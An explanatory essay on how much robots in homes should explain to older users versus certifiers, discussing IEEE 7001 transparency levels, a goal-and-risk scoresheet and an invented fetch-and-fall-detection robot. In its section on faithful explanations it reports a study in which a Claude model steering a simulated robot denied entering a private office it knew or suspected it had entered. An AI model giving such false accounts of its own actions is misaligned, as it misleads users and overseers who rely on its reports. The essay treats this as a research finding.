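# What users of domestic and assistive robots need explained, and what certifiers need

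## The older person, the certifier and the robot they both need to understand

A domestic robot works in a private home, such as a self-steering vacuum cleaner or a machine that fetches things. An assistive robot helps a person with daily living and may bring objects, give reminders or call for help. A certifier is an agency or independent body that judges whether such a robot is safe and fit for a stated use. In *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI*, Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez (2025) write that an elderly person who relies on a domestic robot to keep living independently would need less information about how it functions and which tasks it does badly than an agency that certifies such robots for homes.

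They offer this as an illustration, not as the result of a study. They argue that nobody can judge whether an explanation is adequate without knowing who needs it, what that person is trying to do, what can go wrong and how much risk is acceptable. The roboticist Alan Winfield had already made a similar point in a 2017 blog post. He wrote that an elderly relative need not understand her care robot as well as the engineer who repairs it, but she should be able to ask the robot why it just did something unexpected and get an answer she can understand. He added that certifiers need technical details of how the machine works and verified test results.

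### What each of them has to decide

The older person makes small decisions many times a day. She decides whether to ask the robot for a glass of water or get up herself, whether to take her evening tablet when the robot has reminded her but she can't remember taking it, and whether she can leave her alarm pendant on the bedside table because the robot calls for help anyway. A bad decision about the water results in a broken glass, but one about the tablet or the pendant could lead to her taking a double dose or lying on the floor all night after a fall.

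She can also trust the robot too little. If she doesn't use it, she loses help that might have kept her in her own home for longer. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021) point out in *IEEE P7001*, a paper on a draft transparency standard from the engineering association IEEE, that a vulnerable person might feel very unsure about robots. They therefore want a care robot to be predictable and never to frighten its user.

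The certifier makes decisions rarely, and for people it will never meet. It has to judge whether a robot is safe enough for a particular use in roughly a particular kind of home. Wrongly approving the robot puts the same fault into every home where it is used, while wrongly rejecting it denies it to people who would have managed well with it. How much evidence the certifier should ask for depends on how critical the system is. Winfield and colleagues contrast a driverless vehicle's autopilot with music recommendation software, where a fault is unlikely to endanger anyone's life. A robot that someone relies on to summon help after a fall seems much closer to the autopilot.

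The older person and the certifier also differ in what they know and what they can test, not just in how much information they need. The certifier can run the fall detector through hundreds of trials, which the older person cannot do, but does not know which doors she closes at night or whether she drinks from glass or plastic.

### An example robot

An invented robot helps to keep all this concrete. It has wheels, one arm, a camera and a microphone. It fetches objects on request, reminds its user to take her medication at set hours and calls for help after a fall. It has three limitations:

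- It drops wet glasses.
- It misses falls behind closed doors.
- It cannot tell whether its user has swallowed a pill.

She will find out about the glasses when they break, and after the second one she will probably stop asking for them, whatever the manual says. She won't learn about the doors from daily life, though. The robot could work without fault for two years before she discovered the gap by falling in the bathroom. The pill reminder itself works every time, but she or her daughter may wrongly infer from a reminder at eight o'clock that she took the tablet at eight o'clock.

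Winfield and colleagues imagine a user who asks a care robot what it would do if she fell down or forgot her medicine. Rivière and Denain (2026) observe in *Where Autonomy Works*, a survey of robot abilities for the research group Epoch AI, that a robot can be ten centimetres off when it crosses a room but not when it grasps a glass. The recurring question is how to decide which of these limitations a person must understand, and how well.

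### What robots do in homes at the end of 2026

The example robot is somewhat ahead of what people can buy. The household robots that sell in quantity are for cleaning and lawn-mowing, a market that Rivière and Denain put at about $10 billion. In February 2026 they found that most tasks in which a robot handles objects remained in the laboratory, with laundry folding and tidying the closest to real use. Several companies have since put humanoid robots in homes or taken steps towards doing so, often with a person operating them. Tau Robotics sends cleaning robots to homes in San Francisco for $30 an hour, in a pilot open to 1,000 households, according to CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen*. As of 3 December, a person still operated each robot from a central location with help from AI, according to Maxam's *San Francisco residents can now book humanoid robots for regular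 home cleaning* (2026). 1X is taking orders for NEO, a humanoid that it describes as arriving with "basic autonomy"; for complex tasks that NEO does not know, a 1X employee can supervise it remotely at scheduled times. The functions that 1X promised from the first day include fetching items, according to The Robot Report, and 1X planned its first deliveries to private customers for the end of 2026, according to heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026*. In China, GigaAI has set aside 100 of its SeeLight S1 robots for household trials. Shen and Du's *China’s first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials* (2026) reported in June that the trials had begun, while China Daily's *Robot housekeepers set to enter homes in trial* (2026) put the start in the third quarter. The clearest number for work in unfamiliar homes comes from the Californian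 company Figure. Its robots were tested on tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds in 30 such homes, and they finished the whole task in 56% of trials, as Salvador's *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (2026) reported in October.

Remote operation complicates explanations. If a person in an office was steering the arm when the robot dropped a glass, an answer about grip sensors is irrelevant, and the user first needs to understand that someone can see into her kitchen. A robot's good record may also be partly due to the operator, so a certifier would want to know how the robot performs when the connection drops.

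### The terms, applied to the example robot

An *explanation* is information that helps someone understand how the robot works or why it did something. "I put the glass back because it was slipping" is an explanation, and so is a manual page that lists the rooms where the fall detector works. The *depth* of an explanation is how much detail it gives about the robot's workings, performance and limitations.

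*Transparency* is a wider term, which Winfield and colleagues define as the passing of information from an autonomous system, or from its designers, to a stakeholder. The information has to be honest, relevant to the causes of what the system did or decided, and in a form that is meaningful to the recipient. Because the definition includes designers, the maker can provide transparency without using the robot to communicate, for example by giving the certifier its test records for the fall detector or giving the user a card that reads "Leave the bathroom door open".

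They define *explainability* more narrowly, as the extent to which non-experts can access the system's internal state and decision-making. By this definition, the fall detector's source code makes the robot more transparent to a certifier but no more explainable. Winikoff and colleagues instead apply the term to everyone with a stake in the system, including certifiers, and count access to source code and developers among the things that help people understand explanations. Their broader definition is more useful for comparing an older person with a certifier, because under the narrow one only the older person needs explainability.

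A *global explanation* describes how a system works in general and how well it works. For the example robot, it would cover the components, what happens between a fall and the phone call, and the robot's performance, risks and limitations. A *local explanation* concerns one action or decision, such as the answer to "Why did you come into the bedroom at three in the morning?" In practice the two can overlap. For example, the user might ask what the robot would do if she fell in the bathroom with the door shut. Her question is about a single imagined case, but the answer ("probably nothing") states one of the robot's general limitations.

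A local explanation can sound plausible without being true. A *faithful explanation* gives the real reasons for the robot's behaviour. If the robot left a glass on the counter because its grip was slipping, but tells the user that she seemed to have finished her drink, the explanation is unfaithful, however sensible it sounds. Winikoff and colleagues consider an invented reason potentially worse than no explanation, since it can mislead. This is already a concern with robots that run on general-purpose AI models. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) gave several of the AI company Anthropic's Claude models control of a simulated robot in everyday situations. One model, Fable 5.1, denied entering a private office in 62 of 100 simulations despite knowing or suspecting that it had done so. The result shows that a fluent answer to "What did you just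 do?" can be false, but the researchers designed the scenarios to bring out failures, so the figure doesn't indicate how often this would happen in a real home.

A *limitation* is a task or situation in which the robot works poorly or should not be used. Winikoff and colleagues distinguish this from performance, which is how well the system does when people use it as intended. For this robot, the share of dry cups that arrive safely measures performance, while carrying wet glasses is a limitation. Winikoff and colleagues add that edge cases help to document where a limitation begins. Here, useful edge cases would include a glass with a little condensation or a bathroom door left ajar. Companies already publish limitations of the "should not be used" kind. Tau's cleaning robots do not take on tasks involving ladders, outdoor work, biohazards, medication or cash, and an adult must stay home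 for the whole visit, according to PYMNTS's *$30 an Hour Buys a Robot Housekeeper in San Francisco*.

*Residual risk* is the risk that remains after the designer has applied protective measures. Suppose the maker of the example robot puts rubber pads on the gripper and makes the arm move slowly when it holds a glass. Some wet glasses will still fall, and someone may step on the pieces. The maker can warn the user about this remaining risk in the *information for use*, meaning the manual, warnings and labels. Unlike a limitation, which is a property of the robot alone, residual risk also depends on the home. A user who owns only plastic cups faces almost none of the risk from dropped glasses, even though her robot has the same limitation. A user who lives with her husband runs less risk from a fall the robot misses than one who lives alone.

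*Verification* checks that a system meets its specification, and *validation* checks that it suits its intended use. Winfield and colleagues express these as the questions "is this system right?" and "is this the right system?" Suppose the specification requires the example robot to report any fall in the room where it stands within thirty seconds. Testers drop a dummy in front of it two hundred times, and it reports every fall in time, so verification succeeds. Validation could still fail, because the intended user lives alone and shuts the bathroom door, and the robot might miss a fall in there. A certifier who saw only the dummy results would not learn about this risk, which matters most to the user.

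### Three views and four disputes

Views differ on how deep an explanation should go for the older person and for the certifier. Winfield and colleagues give each group, including users and certifiers, its own scale of transparency levels. Winikoff and colleagues base the depth on goals and risks, so the same older person might need a careful account of the fall detector and hardly any account of the arm.

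The remaining view is that certifiers should hold most of the knowledge. A reader commenting on Winfield's blog post wrote that people want to know their food will not make them sick, but they do not travel to the slaughterhouse to check. They assume that the right people are checking, and on this view the buyer of a robot should be able to assume the same.

One can hold parts of all three. They come into conflict over four matters:

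- Whether a lay user, meaning someone without technical training in robotics, needs less information than a certifier or different information. Winfield and colleagues themselves allow that a naive user may need explanations of behaviour that an engineer would find obvious.
- Whether a simple explanation can mislead. "I call for help if you fall" is short and easy to remember, and behind a closed door it is false.
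- Which limitations the user must understand, and whether the maker, the certifier or the user herself decides.
- Whether to fix the depth in advance, in a manual or a standard, or to let the user choose it in conversation by asking the robot for more. The second course works only if she thinks to ask, and someone who has never heard that closed doors matter has little reason to ask about them.

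## The view that each group of people should have its own level of transparency

Winfield wrote about the elderly relative and her care robot in January 2017, a month after IEEE approved a project to write a standard on the same subject, and he chaired the project's working group. Winfield and colleagues described the draft, P7001, in 2021, and IEEE (2022) published the final text as IEEE 7001-2021 in March 2022.

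The blog post starts from a proposition Winfield called radical: it should always be possible to find out why an autonomous system made a particular decision. What counts as finding out depends on who is asking. Winfield applied this to care robots and to medicine, where nobody expects a patient to understand the reasons for a diagnosis program's advice as well as her doctor does. He concluded that a system has to be transparent to each group of people separately.

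IEEE kept both the principle and the care robot in the published standard. It argues that if a care robot behaves in puzzling ways, the people around it will have less confidence in it and use it less. IEEE also warns that an otherwise well-designed system may not be transparent, because transparency has to be designed in. A standard is useful in practice because a care provider that wants a robot to answer questions about its own behaviour has to ask for this before the maker builds it, and needs some way to check it afterwards. General principles give little help with specifying this or checking it. Winfield and colleagues cite a survey in which 73 of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines included transparency, but they complain that such documents each define it in their own vague way.

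### Five groups, five scores

The standard covers five groups:

- Users, who need a simple way to understand what the robot is doing and why.
- Bystanders and the wider public, who should be able to recognise the machine as a machine and learn what data it collects about them.
- Safety certifiers, who examine how it makes decisions and how its maker tested it.
- Accident investigators, who have to trace what happened in and around the robot before an accident. In 2017 Winfield wanted the law to forbid any autonomous system that lacks a recorder like an aircraft's.
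- Lawyers and expert witnesses, who draw on what the other groups have and may also want records of how the company manages quality and ethical risk.

All five groups can be involved with one robot. Suppose the example robot misses a fall behind the bathroom door. The woman who fell is its user, and the neighbour who walks past the robot's camera and finds her in the morning is a bystander. An investigator will want the sensor log from that night. The family's lawyer will ask whether the maker ever considered closed doors, and the certifier will have to explain why it approved the fall detector. A plain instruction to keep the door open would have helped the woman but would tell the investigator almost nothing, and the log is no use to her.

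For this reason Winfield and colleagues score each group separately and treat the scores as independent. If the scores were averaged, a maker could offset a missing user manual with excellent legal records. Winfield and colleagues also warn against describing a robot only as "compliant", because a system complies once it reaches level 1 for any one group. The example robot could comply with just its manual and nothing for certifiers. A statement of the result should therefore list every group with its level and the evidence for it.

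The working group's harder problem was how to measure transparency, which is not a physical quantity like energy consumption. It settled on a series of thresholds, numbered 1 to 5. Each describes a property that a system, its documents or its development process must have, and the assessor checks whether that property is demonstrably present. Level 0 means no transparency, and level 5 is the maximum achievable. Winfield and colleagues present the number of levels as a compromise, with enough to be informative but few enough that people can tell neighbouring levels apart.

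The scale was deliberately designed so that a good present-day robot would not score well. Level 1 requires what well-designed systems already have or could easily add, while the higher levels go beyond normal practice and in places depend on unfinished research. A low score is therefore no disgrace, and makers can use the scale to plan improvements as well as to advertise. They don't need to run a user study, because robots are scored by inspection.

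### What the user gets

The 2021 paper contains an abbreviated table of user levels that covers only robots. Winikoff and colleagues summarise the standard's own levels, which apply to autonomous systems in general. The two versions differ slightly up to level 4 and substantially at level 5.

| Level | Draft version for robots (Winfield and colleagues) | The standard's version (summary by Winikoff and colleagues) |
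|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | No transparency |
| 1 | A manual on how the robot will behave in different circumstances | Information on how the system works in general, including any relevant data |
| 2 | The manual as an interactive visualisation or simulation | The level 1 information in interactive form |
| 3 | A "why did you just do that?" function that answers in speech or text | Answers to "why?" questions about specific cases |
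| 4 | A "what would you do if...?" function | Answers to hypothetical "what if?" questions |
| 5 | Not defined | Continuous explanation that adapts to the user's information needs and context |

For the example robot, level 1 would be a printed manual with a page on the rooms where fall detection works. The draft wording seems to suit an older person better than the later summary does, because a list of what the robot does in each circumstance is more useful to her than a general account of how it works. At level 2, she could open a picture of a flat on a tablet, shut its bathroom door, make a figure fall behind it and see that no call goes out.

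The "why did you just do that?" function of level 3 would let her ask about the glass that the robot left on the counter. It would not help with the bathroom door, because the function in the draft explains the robot's previous action, and when the robot misses a fall there is no action to explain. Winikoff and colleagues, who think the standard covers explanations too thinly, list "why not?" among the questions missing from it. Even with a "why not?" function, she could ask only after she had been lying on the floor.

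Level 4 does cover the case of the door, provided she asks about it. Winfield and colleagues expect that answers to hypothetical questions would let a user build a mental picture of how the robot behaves in different situations. On the first evening, for example, she might go through the flat asking what the robot would do if she fell in different places, including a room with the door shut.

At level 5 she might not have to ask. A robot that explains itself continuously and adapts to her could mention the door the first time it finds the door closed, repeat the warning a week later if she keeps closing it, and stop once she has shown that she knows. When the 2021 paper appeared, nobody had defined this level for users, and Winfield and colleagues considered even levels 3 and 4 beyond the state of the art in robotics.

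Research has made some progress since. *Personalised Explanations in Long-term Human-Robot Interactions* (Gebellí, Garrell and colleagues, 2025) used large language models to adapt explanations to what a user already knew, for a robot patrolling a hospital and another assisting in a kitchen. The best design first generated an explanation and then personalised it, cutting detail only where the user had related knowledge. This is close to what level 5 describes. A wider survey, *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (2026), has its own scale from 0 to 5. A system at level 2 of that scale detects when its behaviour needs explaining and explains it unprompted, and a system at level 3 also tailors the explanation to different audiences. None of the approaches that researchers had built got past level 2. The levels of the two scales don't match exactly, but on both scales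 tailoring is still mostly a goal.

### Why the user levels do not add up

For accident investigators, each level includes those below it. Level 2 is a log of sensor inputs, user commands and motor outputs. Level 3 puts that log in a standard format and adds the robot's high-level decisions, and level 4 adds the reasons for those decisions.

Winfield and colleagues, however, call the user levels non-cumulative and give the example of a designer who provides an interactive visualisation instead of a manual, or provides both. A manual, a simulation and a "why" function are separate products, so a maker can build any of them without the others. It would also be odd to deny a robot credit for answering spoken questions well just because it has no manual.

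Because of this flexibility, "Level 4 for users" could describe a robot with a manual, a simulation and both question functions, or one that answers "what if" questions but has no manual. With the second robot, the woman would learn about closed doors only if she happened to ask. The highest number alone is therefore a poor summary, and Winfield and colleagues instead list every user level that a product has ("1, 2") in their own examples.

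It is also doubtful that each level describes a greater degree of transparency than the one before, although Winfield and colleagues write that it does. The order is plausible as a ranking of technical difficulty. For the example robot's three limitations, though, a one-line warning in a manual (level 1) would help more with the bathroom door than any number of good answers about past actions (level 3).

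### What the certifier gets

At the lowest certifier level, the maker provides documents showing how it verified and validated the system, including at least a technical specification. In the 2021 paper's worked examples, descriptions of the system and of how the maker validated it are enough for level 2, and a high-level model or simulation of the robot is enough for level 3.

Beyond these, Winfield and colleagues mention source code and all the materials a certifier would need to repeat the verification and validation, such as test metrics and benchmarks. For systems that learn, they add the composition and source of the training data. They assign these items to "higher levels" without giving numbers. The published IEEE standard includes the data sets used to train a system in its scope.

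Each of these steps lets the certifier inspect more of the robot. It learns from the specification that the fall detector covers the room where the robot stands. It can use a simulation to close every door in a virtual flat and count the missed falls. It might discover from the training data that all the recorded falls took place in open, well-lit rooms, and worry about a dark hallway that no one had thought to test.

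For users, by contrast, a higher level mostly changes how and when they receive an explanation. A user can learn about the bathroom door from a booklet, a simulation or the robot's own voice, and the content may be the same each time. So a user at level 4 hasn't necessarily learned more than a user at level 1, and level 3 for users does not mean the same depth of explanation as level 3 for certifiers.

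The working group also argued about whether a plain record, such as a log, is enough or whether someone has to put it in context. Context makes information usable for a person without training, but a system that supplies context also interprets events, which can introduce bias or error. The dispute is easier to settle one group at a time. A certifier can work from raw records and has good reason to distrust a summary from the machine it is judging, whereas the woman at home can't use raw records and has to accept some interpretation. No single rule about logs and explanations would suit them both, which may be the best argument for separate scales.

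### A cleaning robot for care homes

Winfield and colleagues demonstrate the method on an invented company, nextVac, which makes robot vacuum cleaners for private homes and wants to sell a new line to hospitals, clinics and homes for older people. The company first visits such places and talks to healthcare staff, facilities managers and cleaning contractors. Then, before designing anything, it records the transparency level the product needs for each group in a System Transparency Specification.

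For users, the company chooses levels 1 and 2. It will write a comprehensive manual on use and maintenance, following an existing standard for information for use, and an interactive online guide for the robot's operators and the building's managers. It rejects levels 3 and 4 because the robot will have only a few behaviours, which it will signal with warning lights and sounds, so the company does not expect it to need a complex interface for communicating with people.

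The company aims higher for certifiers, at level 3. It will have the robot certified against relevant safety standards, supply descriptions of the system and its validation, and build a simulation that certifiers can use. Accident investigators also get level 3, which for them means a log that includes high-level decisions. The company considers levels 4 and 5 inessential for them because the robot has few behaviours and does not learn.

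Winfield and colleagues draw attention to these refusals. A company that leaves out a "why" function has to write down its reason, which other people can then dispute. The reason holds up fairly well here, because a spoken explanation adds little when a vacuum cleaner stops in a corridor and a light shows that something is blocking it. The same reason would fail for the example robot, which fetches, reminds and calls for help, because its most dangerous behaviour is failing to act.

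The specification's users are operators and facilities managers. Oddly, the residents, who share their corridors and perhaps their bedrooms with the robot, seem to count as members of the public, who get lights, sounds, visible cues to where the sensors are, and published information about data. Winfield and colleagues do not discuss this. Residents are also missing from the list of people the company consults. An article in IEEE Robotics & Automation Magazine (2019) had already pointed out that a robot in healthcare involves the managers who decided to buy it, the staff who work with it and family members, as well as the end user. The five groups are a reasonable starting point, but an older person's group can depend on who bought the robot, and the explanation she is entitled to changes with her group.

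The other worked example is an assessment of an existing (though equally fictional) product. RoboTED is a teddy bear with cameras for eyes, an internet connection and a chatbot that talks to the child. Its results look like this beside the nextVac requirements:

| Group | nextVac cleaner, levels required | RoboTED, levels found |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1, 2 | 1, 2 |
| Public and bystanders | 1, 2 | 1 |
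| Certifiers | 3 | 2 |
| Accident investigators | 3 | 2 |
| Lawyers and expert witnesses | 4 | 2 |

A vacuum cleaner that beeps and a toy bear that holds conversations with a small child have the same transparency levels for users, but the content differs. The bear's manual tells parents that their child may become addicted to it, may believe that it cares for them and may trust it too much, and explains how to reduce these risks. The cleaner's levels are those its maker judged necessary, while the bear's are only those an assessor found. The bear's score therefore does not settle whether a manual and a visual guide are enough for a toy that can deceive a child.

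### How a risk assessment picks the level

Winfield and colleagues leave that question to an ethical risk assessment and recommend the method in BS 8611, a 2016 British standard on the ethical design and use of robots. The assessor looks for harms the robot could cause to people, including injury, psychological harm and loss of privacy, and proposes changes to the design. The greater the possible harm if the system fails or someone tampers with it, the more transparency it should have.

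The teddy bear shows most clearly how a hazard can lead to a design change that raises the level of transparency. Its assessors found two physical hazards, that a child or parent could trip over the bear and that its batteries could overheat, as well as the psychological hazards that the manual now covers. They also found weak security, weak protection of images and voice clips, and no log of events, which would have made an accident almost impossible to investigate. They therefore recommended a data recorder, which raises the bear to level 2 for investigators.

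nextVac follows a slightly different order. The company first drafts its transparency levels, then writes a product specification to match and puts it through the risk assessment. It repeats this cycle until the product is feasible and deals with the risks, so the first set of levels is a guess that the company can correct after the assessment.

For the example robot, such an assessment would probably start with the missed fall, because it could kill someone and daily use gives no hint of it. That is a reason to give the user a prominent page in the manual and a "what would you do if...?" function, and to give the certifier a simulation with doors. The daughter trusts the pill reminder too much, as the parents did the bear, because she treats a reminder as proof that the pill was taken. A "why" function might help if the robot replied that it had given the reminder at eight but could not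 tell whether anyone had swallowed the tablet. For wet glasses, a line in the manual would be enough.

More transparency is not always better. Winfield and colleagues note that some of the bear's explanations could reveal personal information about its owner, and that explanations can produce over-confidence. A robot that tells anyone why it came into the room might reveal its user's medication to a visitor. This is another reason to use a risk assessment to set the level of transparency instead of demanding the highest.

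The assessment gives no formula, however. P7001 sets requirements, while BS 8611 offers guidelines, according to *On the relationship between Benchmarking, Standards and Certification in Robotics and AI* (2023). The levels are therefore firmly defined, but choosing between them takes judgement. Two competent assessors could agree about every hazard of the example robot and still disagree on whether it needs a "what if" function. The result also applies to the whole robot, although the robot's three limitations call for three different treatments.

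### The standard in use

Heinisch, Kirchhoff and colleagues (2024), in *Physiological data for affective computing in HRI with anthropomorphic service robots*, tried out IEEE 7001 in a mock hardware store, where 146 participants dealt with a humanlike robot shop assistant. A hidden operator selected the robot's lines. One version of the robot followed the standard's provisions for non-expert users, the public and bystanders. It volunteered information about the drills on sale, named its sources, offered details of how the store would use personal data, and announced "I will open my hand now" before it let go of a bottle. The researchers also put up explanatory signs.

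Everyone who met the transparent robot opened a customer account, which meant giving a name and email address. With the neutral robot, which only referred customers to a website for data protection, 77% did. This difference may not be due to the standard. In another version, the robot behaved exactly like the neutral one until it dropped a bottle at the end, after asking for personal data, and 95% opened an account. With only about twenty people per version, a gap of that size can evidently arise by chance. The transparent robot also asked for the data more empathetically. Handing over an email address shows that a customer is willing to share it, but not that they understand what the store will do with it. The participants were mostly young people from a university, so the result is even weaker evidence about older people at home.

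IEEE has not revised the standard and still lists the 2021 edition as active. Winfield and colleagues named two signs of success: people would apply the standard to real systems, and others would develop versions for particular fields, such as healthcare, under numbers like 7001.1 and 7001.2. IEEE also describes the standard as an "umbrella" for such versions. The working group has no active projects, so it is not writing a version for care robots or any other field.

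Researchers have continued to cite the standard, including in the policy paper *Embodied AI* (2025), *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) and *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026). Winikoff and colleagues modelled their scoresheet on the standard's. A citation is weak evidence of use, since it doesn't show that any manufacturer has scored a robot it sells.

Newer documents also sort explanations by audience. A technical specification from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, TS 6254, sets out explainability goals for each group of stakeholders, including users, auditors and regulators (ISO/IEC, 2025). Their transparency taxonomy, ISO/IEC 12792, which became a European standard in November 2025, describes items of information and what they mean for the aims of different stakeholders (ISO/IEC, 2025).

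IEEE is also developing a method, P8000.1, that scores AI systems by principle rather than by group of people. IEEE says the method will give a system seven separate scores, one for each of seven principles such as privacy, accountability and transparency, and that the project's working group approved a first draft in April 2026. Certification programmes could build on it. Unless assessors break the transparency score down further, a care robot could earn a good mark because its documents satisfy engineers, even if they explain little to its users. P7001 prevents this by using a separate scale for each group.

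### How much is enough

The example robot could come with either of two manuals. One opens with a drawing of a closed bathroom door and the words "I cannot detect a fall in here." The other has a sentence on page 61 about how detection performance may vary with occlusion. Both describe how the robot will behave in different circumstances, and an assessor who checks that there is a manual could award level 1 to both.

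Defenders of the standard can reply that P7001 counts information as transparent only if its form is meaningful to the person who receives it, and "occlusion" on page 61 is not meaningful to most eighty-year-olds. That is a fair reply, but it means an assessor has to do more than check that a manual exists. Someone has to find out whether older readers understand it by asking them what the robot will do when the door is shut.

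User research suggests that the kind of explanation doesn't determine its effect. In *Impact of Explanations on Transparency in Human Robot Interaction*, short explanations in real time received the highest transparency scores, followed by detailed explanations given when the robot changed its plan. An assessor might well put both under the same "why" level, even though they differ in length and timing. *Measuring Transparency in Intelligent Robots* (Angelopoulos, Lacroix and colleagues, 2024) has since introduced a questionnaire in English, German and Italian that measures how transparent a robot seems to people, including how explainable and predictable they find it. The questionnaire could complement an inspection by identifying a robot that has every required function but still confuses its owner. It would be less good at identifying a robot that seems clear but leaves its owner with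 a false belief.

The standard covers vacuum cleaners, chatbots and driverless cars, so it reasonably sets no fixed amounts of information. Any given number of pages or warnings would be unsuitable for most of them, and the field-specific versions were supposed to supply the detail. But Winfield and colleagues also report that it was sometimes hard to foresee what a group would want transparency for, and that without knowing the purpose they found it hard to decide what to require or how to measure compliance. Users have too many different purposes to be treated as one group. A user might want a glass of water, or she might be deciding whether to leave her alarm pendant on the bedside table. She is at the same level in both cases, but the second decision calls for far more knowledge of the robot.

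## The view that goals and risks set the depth

Winikoff and colleagues start from decisions like these rather than from groups of people. At AAMAS 2025, a conference on autonomous agents, they presented a scoresheet for assessing how explainable a system is. Before filling it in, an assessor has to decide who the stakeholders are, what their goals are and how much risk is acceptable. Information is then adequate if it gives those people the understanding their goals require. By that test, forty pages about the fall detector are inadequate for someone about to take off her alarm pendant if they don't mention the door.

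Before the scoresheet appeared, Rosenfeld and Richardson (2019) argued in *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems* that the type of explanation depends on why a system needs explaining, and that the need ranges from none to critical. An organisation that accepts this still needs a way to apply it, and Winikoff and colleagues found that the existing tools were not detailed enough. The European Union's self-assessment list for trustworthy AI has only two questions on explanation: whether the developer explained the system's decisions to users, and whether it keeps checking that they understand them. IEEE 7001 sets levels, but a medical diagnosis system assessed in its appendix could meet them without showing a doctor its level of confidence or what would have to change for it to recommend something else.

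### What the assessor fills in

The scoresheet is short and consists mostly of tick boxes. The first part covers an outsider's access to the source code, any training data, the developers, and trusted experts in the field where people will use the system. Winikoff and colleagues advise assessors to note separately how quickly the developers reply and whether they might be reluctant to discuss a weakness. The next part covers whether the system's explanations of its actions reflect its real reasons. The assessor rates the explanations' reliability as low or high and records what the developers did to ensure it.

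Most of the remaining boxes concern local explanations. The assessor records whether these can vary from person to person, whether the user can ask for more, and whether they include the system's confidence and how far they apply to other cases. Other boxes cover the concepts that appear in explanations, such as goals and beliefs, and whether the system generates answers itself or a person has to put them together.

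There are also boxes for the kinds of question the system can answer. Besides "why?" and "what if?", they include two that would suit the bathroom door. A user would ask "How to be?" to learn what would have to change to get a certain result, and the example robot could answer, "Leave the door open and I will be able to see you." She would ask "How to still be?" to learn what could change without affecting the result, such as how far she can close the door before the robot loses sight of her.

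Global explanations have only two boxes, one for how the system works and one for how well it works. Each box covers a lot, so Winikoff and colleagues add a separate checklist. An explanation of how the system works should cover its structure (the parts) and its process (what they do and in what order). An explanation of how well it works should cover performance, risks, including ethical ones, and limitations. If the system learned from data, the explanation should also include where the data came from and how the developers selected, cleaned and used it.

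An assessor would normally tick "how well" only if all three of its items were adequate. A brochure that advertises 98% detection but doesn't mention closed doors would fail for both the older person and the certifier.

### The checklist for a woman who lives with her husband

Winikoff and colleagues mention their elderly user and their certifier in one sentence but do not fill in a checklist for either. Anyone who wanted to do so for the example robot would first have to invent the goals and risks.

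Suppose the woman lives with her husband and wears her alarm pendant. She wants the robot to fetch things and remind her about her tablets. If it misses a fall, she can press the pendant or shout, so she will probably wait only a few minutes for help. The certifier has to judge whether the robot is fit for fetching and reminding in homes with another adult, with the fall detector as a backup.

| Checklist item | Enough for the older person | Enough for the certifier |
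|---|---|---|
| Structure | It has an arm, a camera and a microphone, and it cannot phone anyone without the internet | All hardware and software parts, and which functions share them |
| Process | If it sees her fall, it phones her daughter within half a minute | Every step from the camera image to the phone call, and what happens when a step fails |
| Performance | It brings dry cups reliably but slowly | Success rates for each function, the number of trials and the homes they took place in |
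| Risks | Broken glass on the floor, a tablet taken twice, a camera in the bedroom | A list of hazards with their likelihood and severity, the protective measures and the residual risk |
| Limitations | It drops wet glasses, misses falls behind closed doors and cannot tell whether she took a tablet | The conditions in which each function starts to fail, with test results from either side of that boundary |
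| Training data: source and size | Nothing | How many falls, whose falls, in what kinds of room, and whether actors staged them |
| Training data: process | Nothing | How the maker chose and labelled the recordings, and whether it kept the test recordings separate |

The user is not going to repair the robot, so she only needs to know about parts whose failure she could notice and fix. The internet connection is one, because she can see that the router is off and turn it back on. The certifier is looking for faults that spread from one part to another. If the fall detector and the arm share a camera, a dirty lens could disable both, and the certifier could not tell this from a list of parts that left out their connections.

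The process matters to her mainly because it affects other people. She should know that if she sits on the floor to reach a low cupboard, the robot may call her daughter. The certifier has to trace the process further, through to the case where the robot calls and nobody answers.

If the user is wrong about the robot's performance, she loses a few minutes or has to walk to the kitchen, so "reliably but slowly" is enough for her. The certifier needs more detail, because a mistake in certification would be repeated in every home. Even a percentage is not enough without the number of trials, which the certifier needs to work out how high the true failure rate could be. If the detector catches all of 200 test falls, for example, it could still miss up to about 1.5% of such falls in the long run, at the usual 95% confidence.

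The user needs to know only about the risks she can reduce, by wearing slippers in the kitchen, keeping her tablets in a box with a compartment for each day, or sending the robot out of the bedroom. The certifier needs a full list of hazards, including those no user could do anything about, such as an overheating battery. It also has to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

At this stage, one plain sentence about each limitation is enough for her. She has other ways to get help, and she probably won't come to harm if she forgets the sentence about the door. The certifier needs to know where each limitation begins. "Closed doors" could mean that the detector works until the door latches, or that it starts missing falls when the door is half shut, and many more homes have half-shut doors than latched ones.

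The two rows on training data are empty for her because, with one exception, she could not do anything with the answers. If she uses a walking frame and the maker recorded no falls by people with walking frames, she needs to know that the detector may not work for her. Winikoff and colleagues treat gaps in the data as possible limitations, so this warning would move up to the row on limitations, in words she can use.

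### The same woman, living alone

Now suppose her husband dies. She keeps the robot and, since it calls for help, leaves the pendant on the bedside table. The robot and the flat are the same, but if the robot misses a fall, she could now spend the night on the bathroom floor.

The limitations row has to deepen most. She now has to be able to say, for each room and time of day, whether the robot would see her, and to remember it when she gets up at three in the morning to use the toilet. Having read one sentence about doors is no longer enough. Under process, she needs to know whom the robot phones if her daughter doesn't answer, which hardly mattered before. Under performance, she needs to know how often the robot misses a fall it should be able to see, and how that compares with the pendant. The risks row should explain what a missed fall would mean for someone living alone. The structure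 row already included the fact about the internet, but she now also needs a way to tell that the connection is down before she needs it.

The rest of the manual can stay as it was, because wet glasses are at most slightly more dangerous than before and the training data are still no use to her. A single depth for the whole manual would therefore not suit her.

The certifier's checklist changes if the maker asks for approval for people who live alone and rely on the robot to summon help, but not when one user's husband dies, because the certifier isn't told. The acceptable miss rate for people living alone is lower, so the certifier needs more evidence. If it will accept at most one miss in a thousand, it needs about 3,000 test falls without a miss to have the same 95% confidence. Even that many tests would be weak evidence if the testers left every door open, or if young actors did all the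 falling. The rows on limitations and training data therefore need more detail, as does the row on performance.

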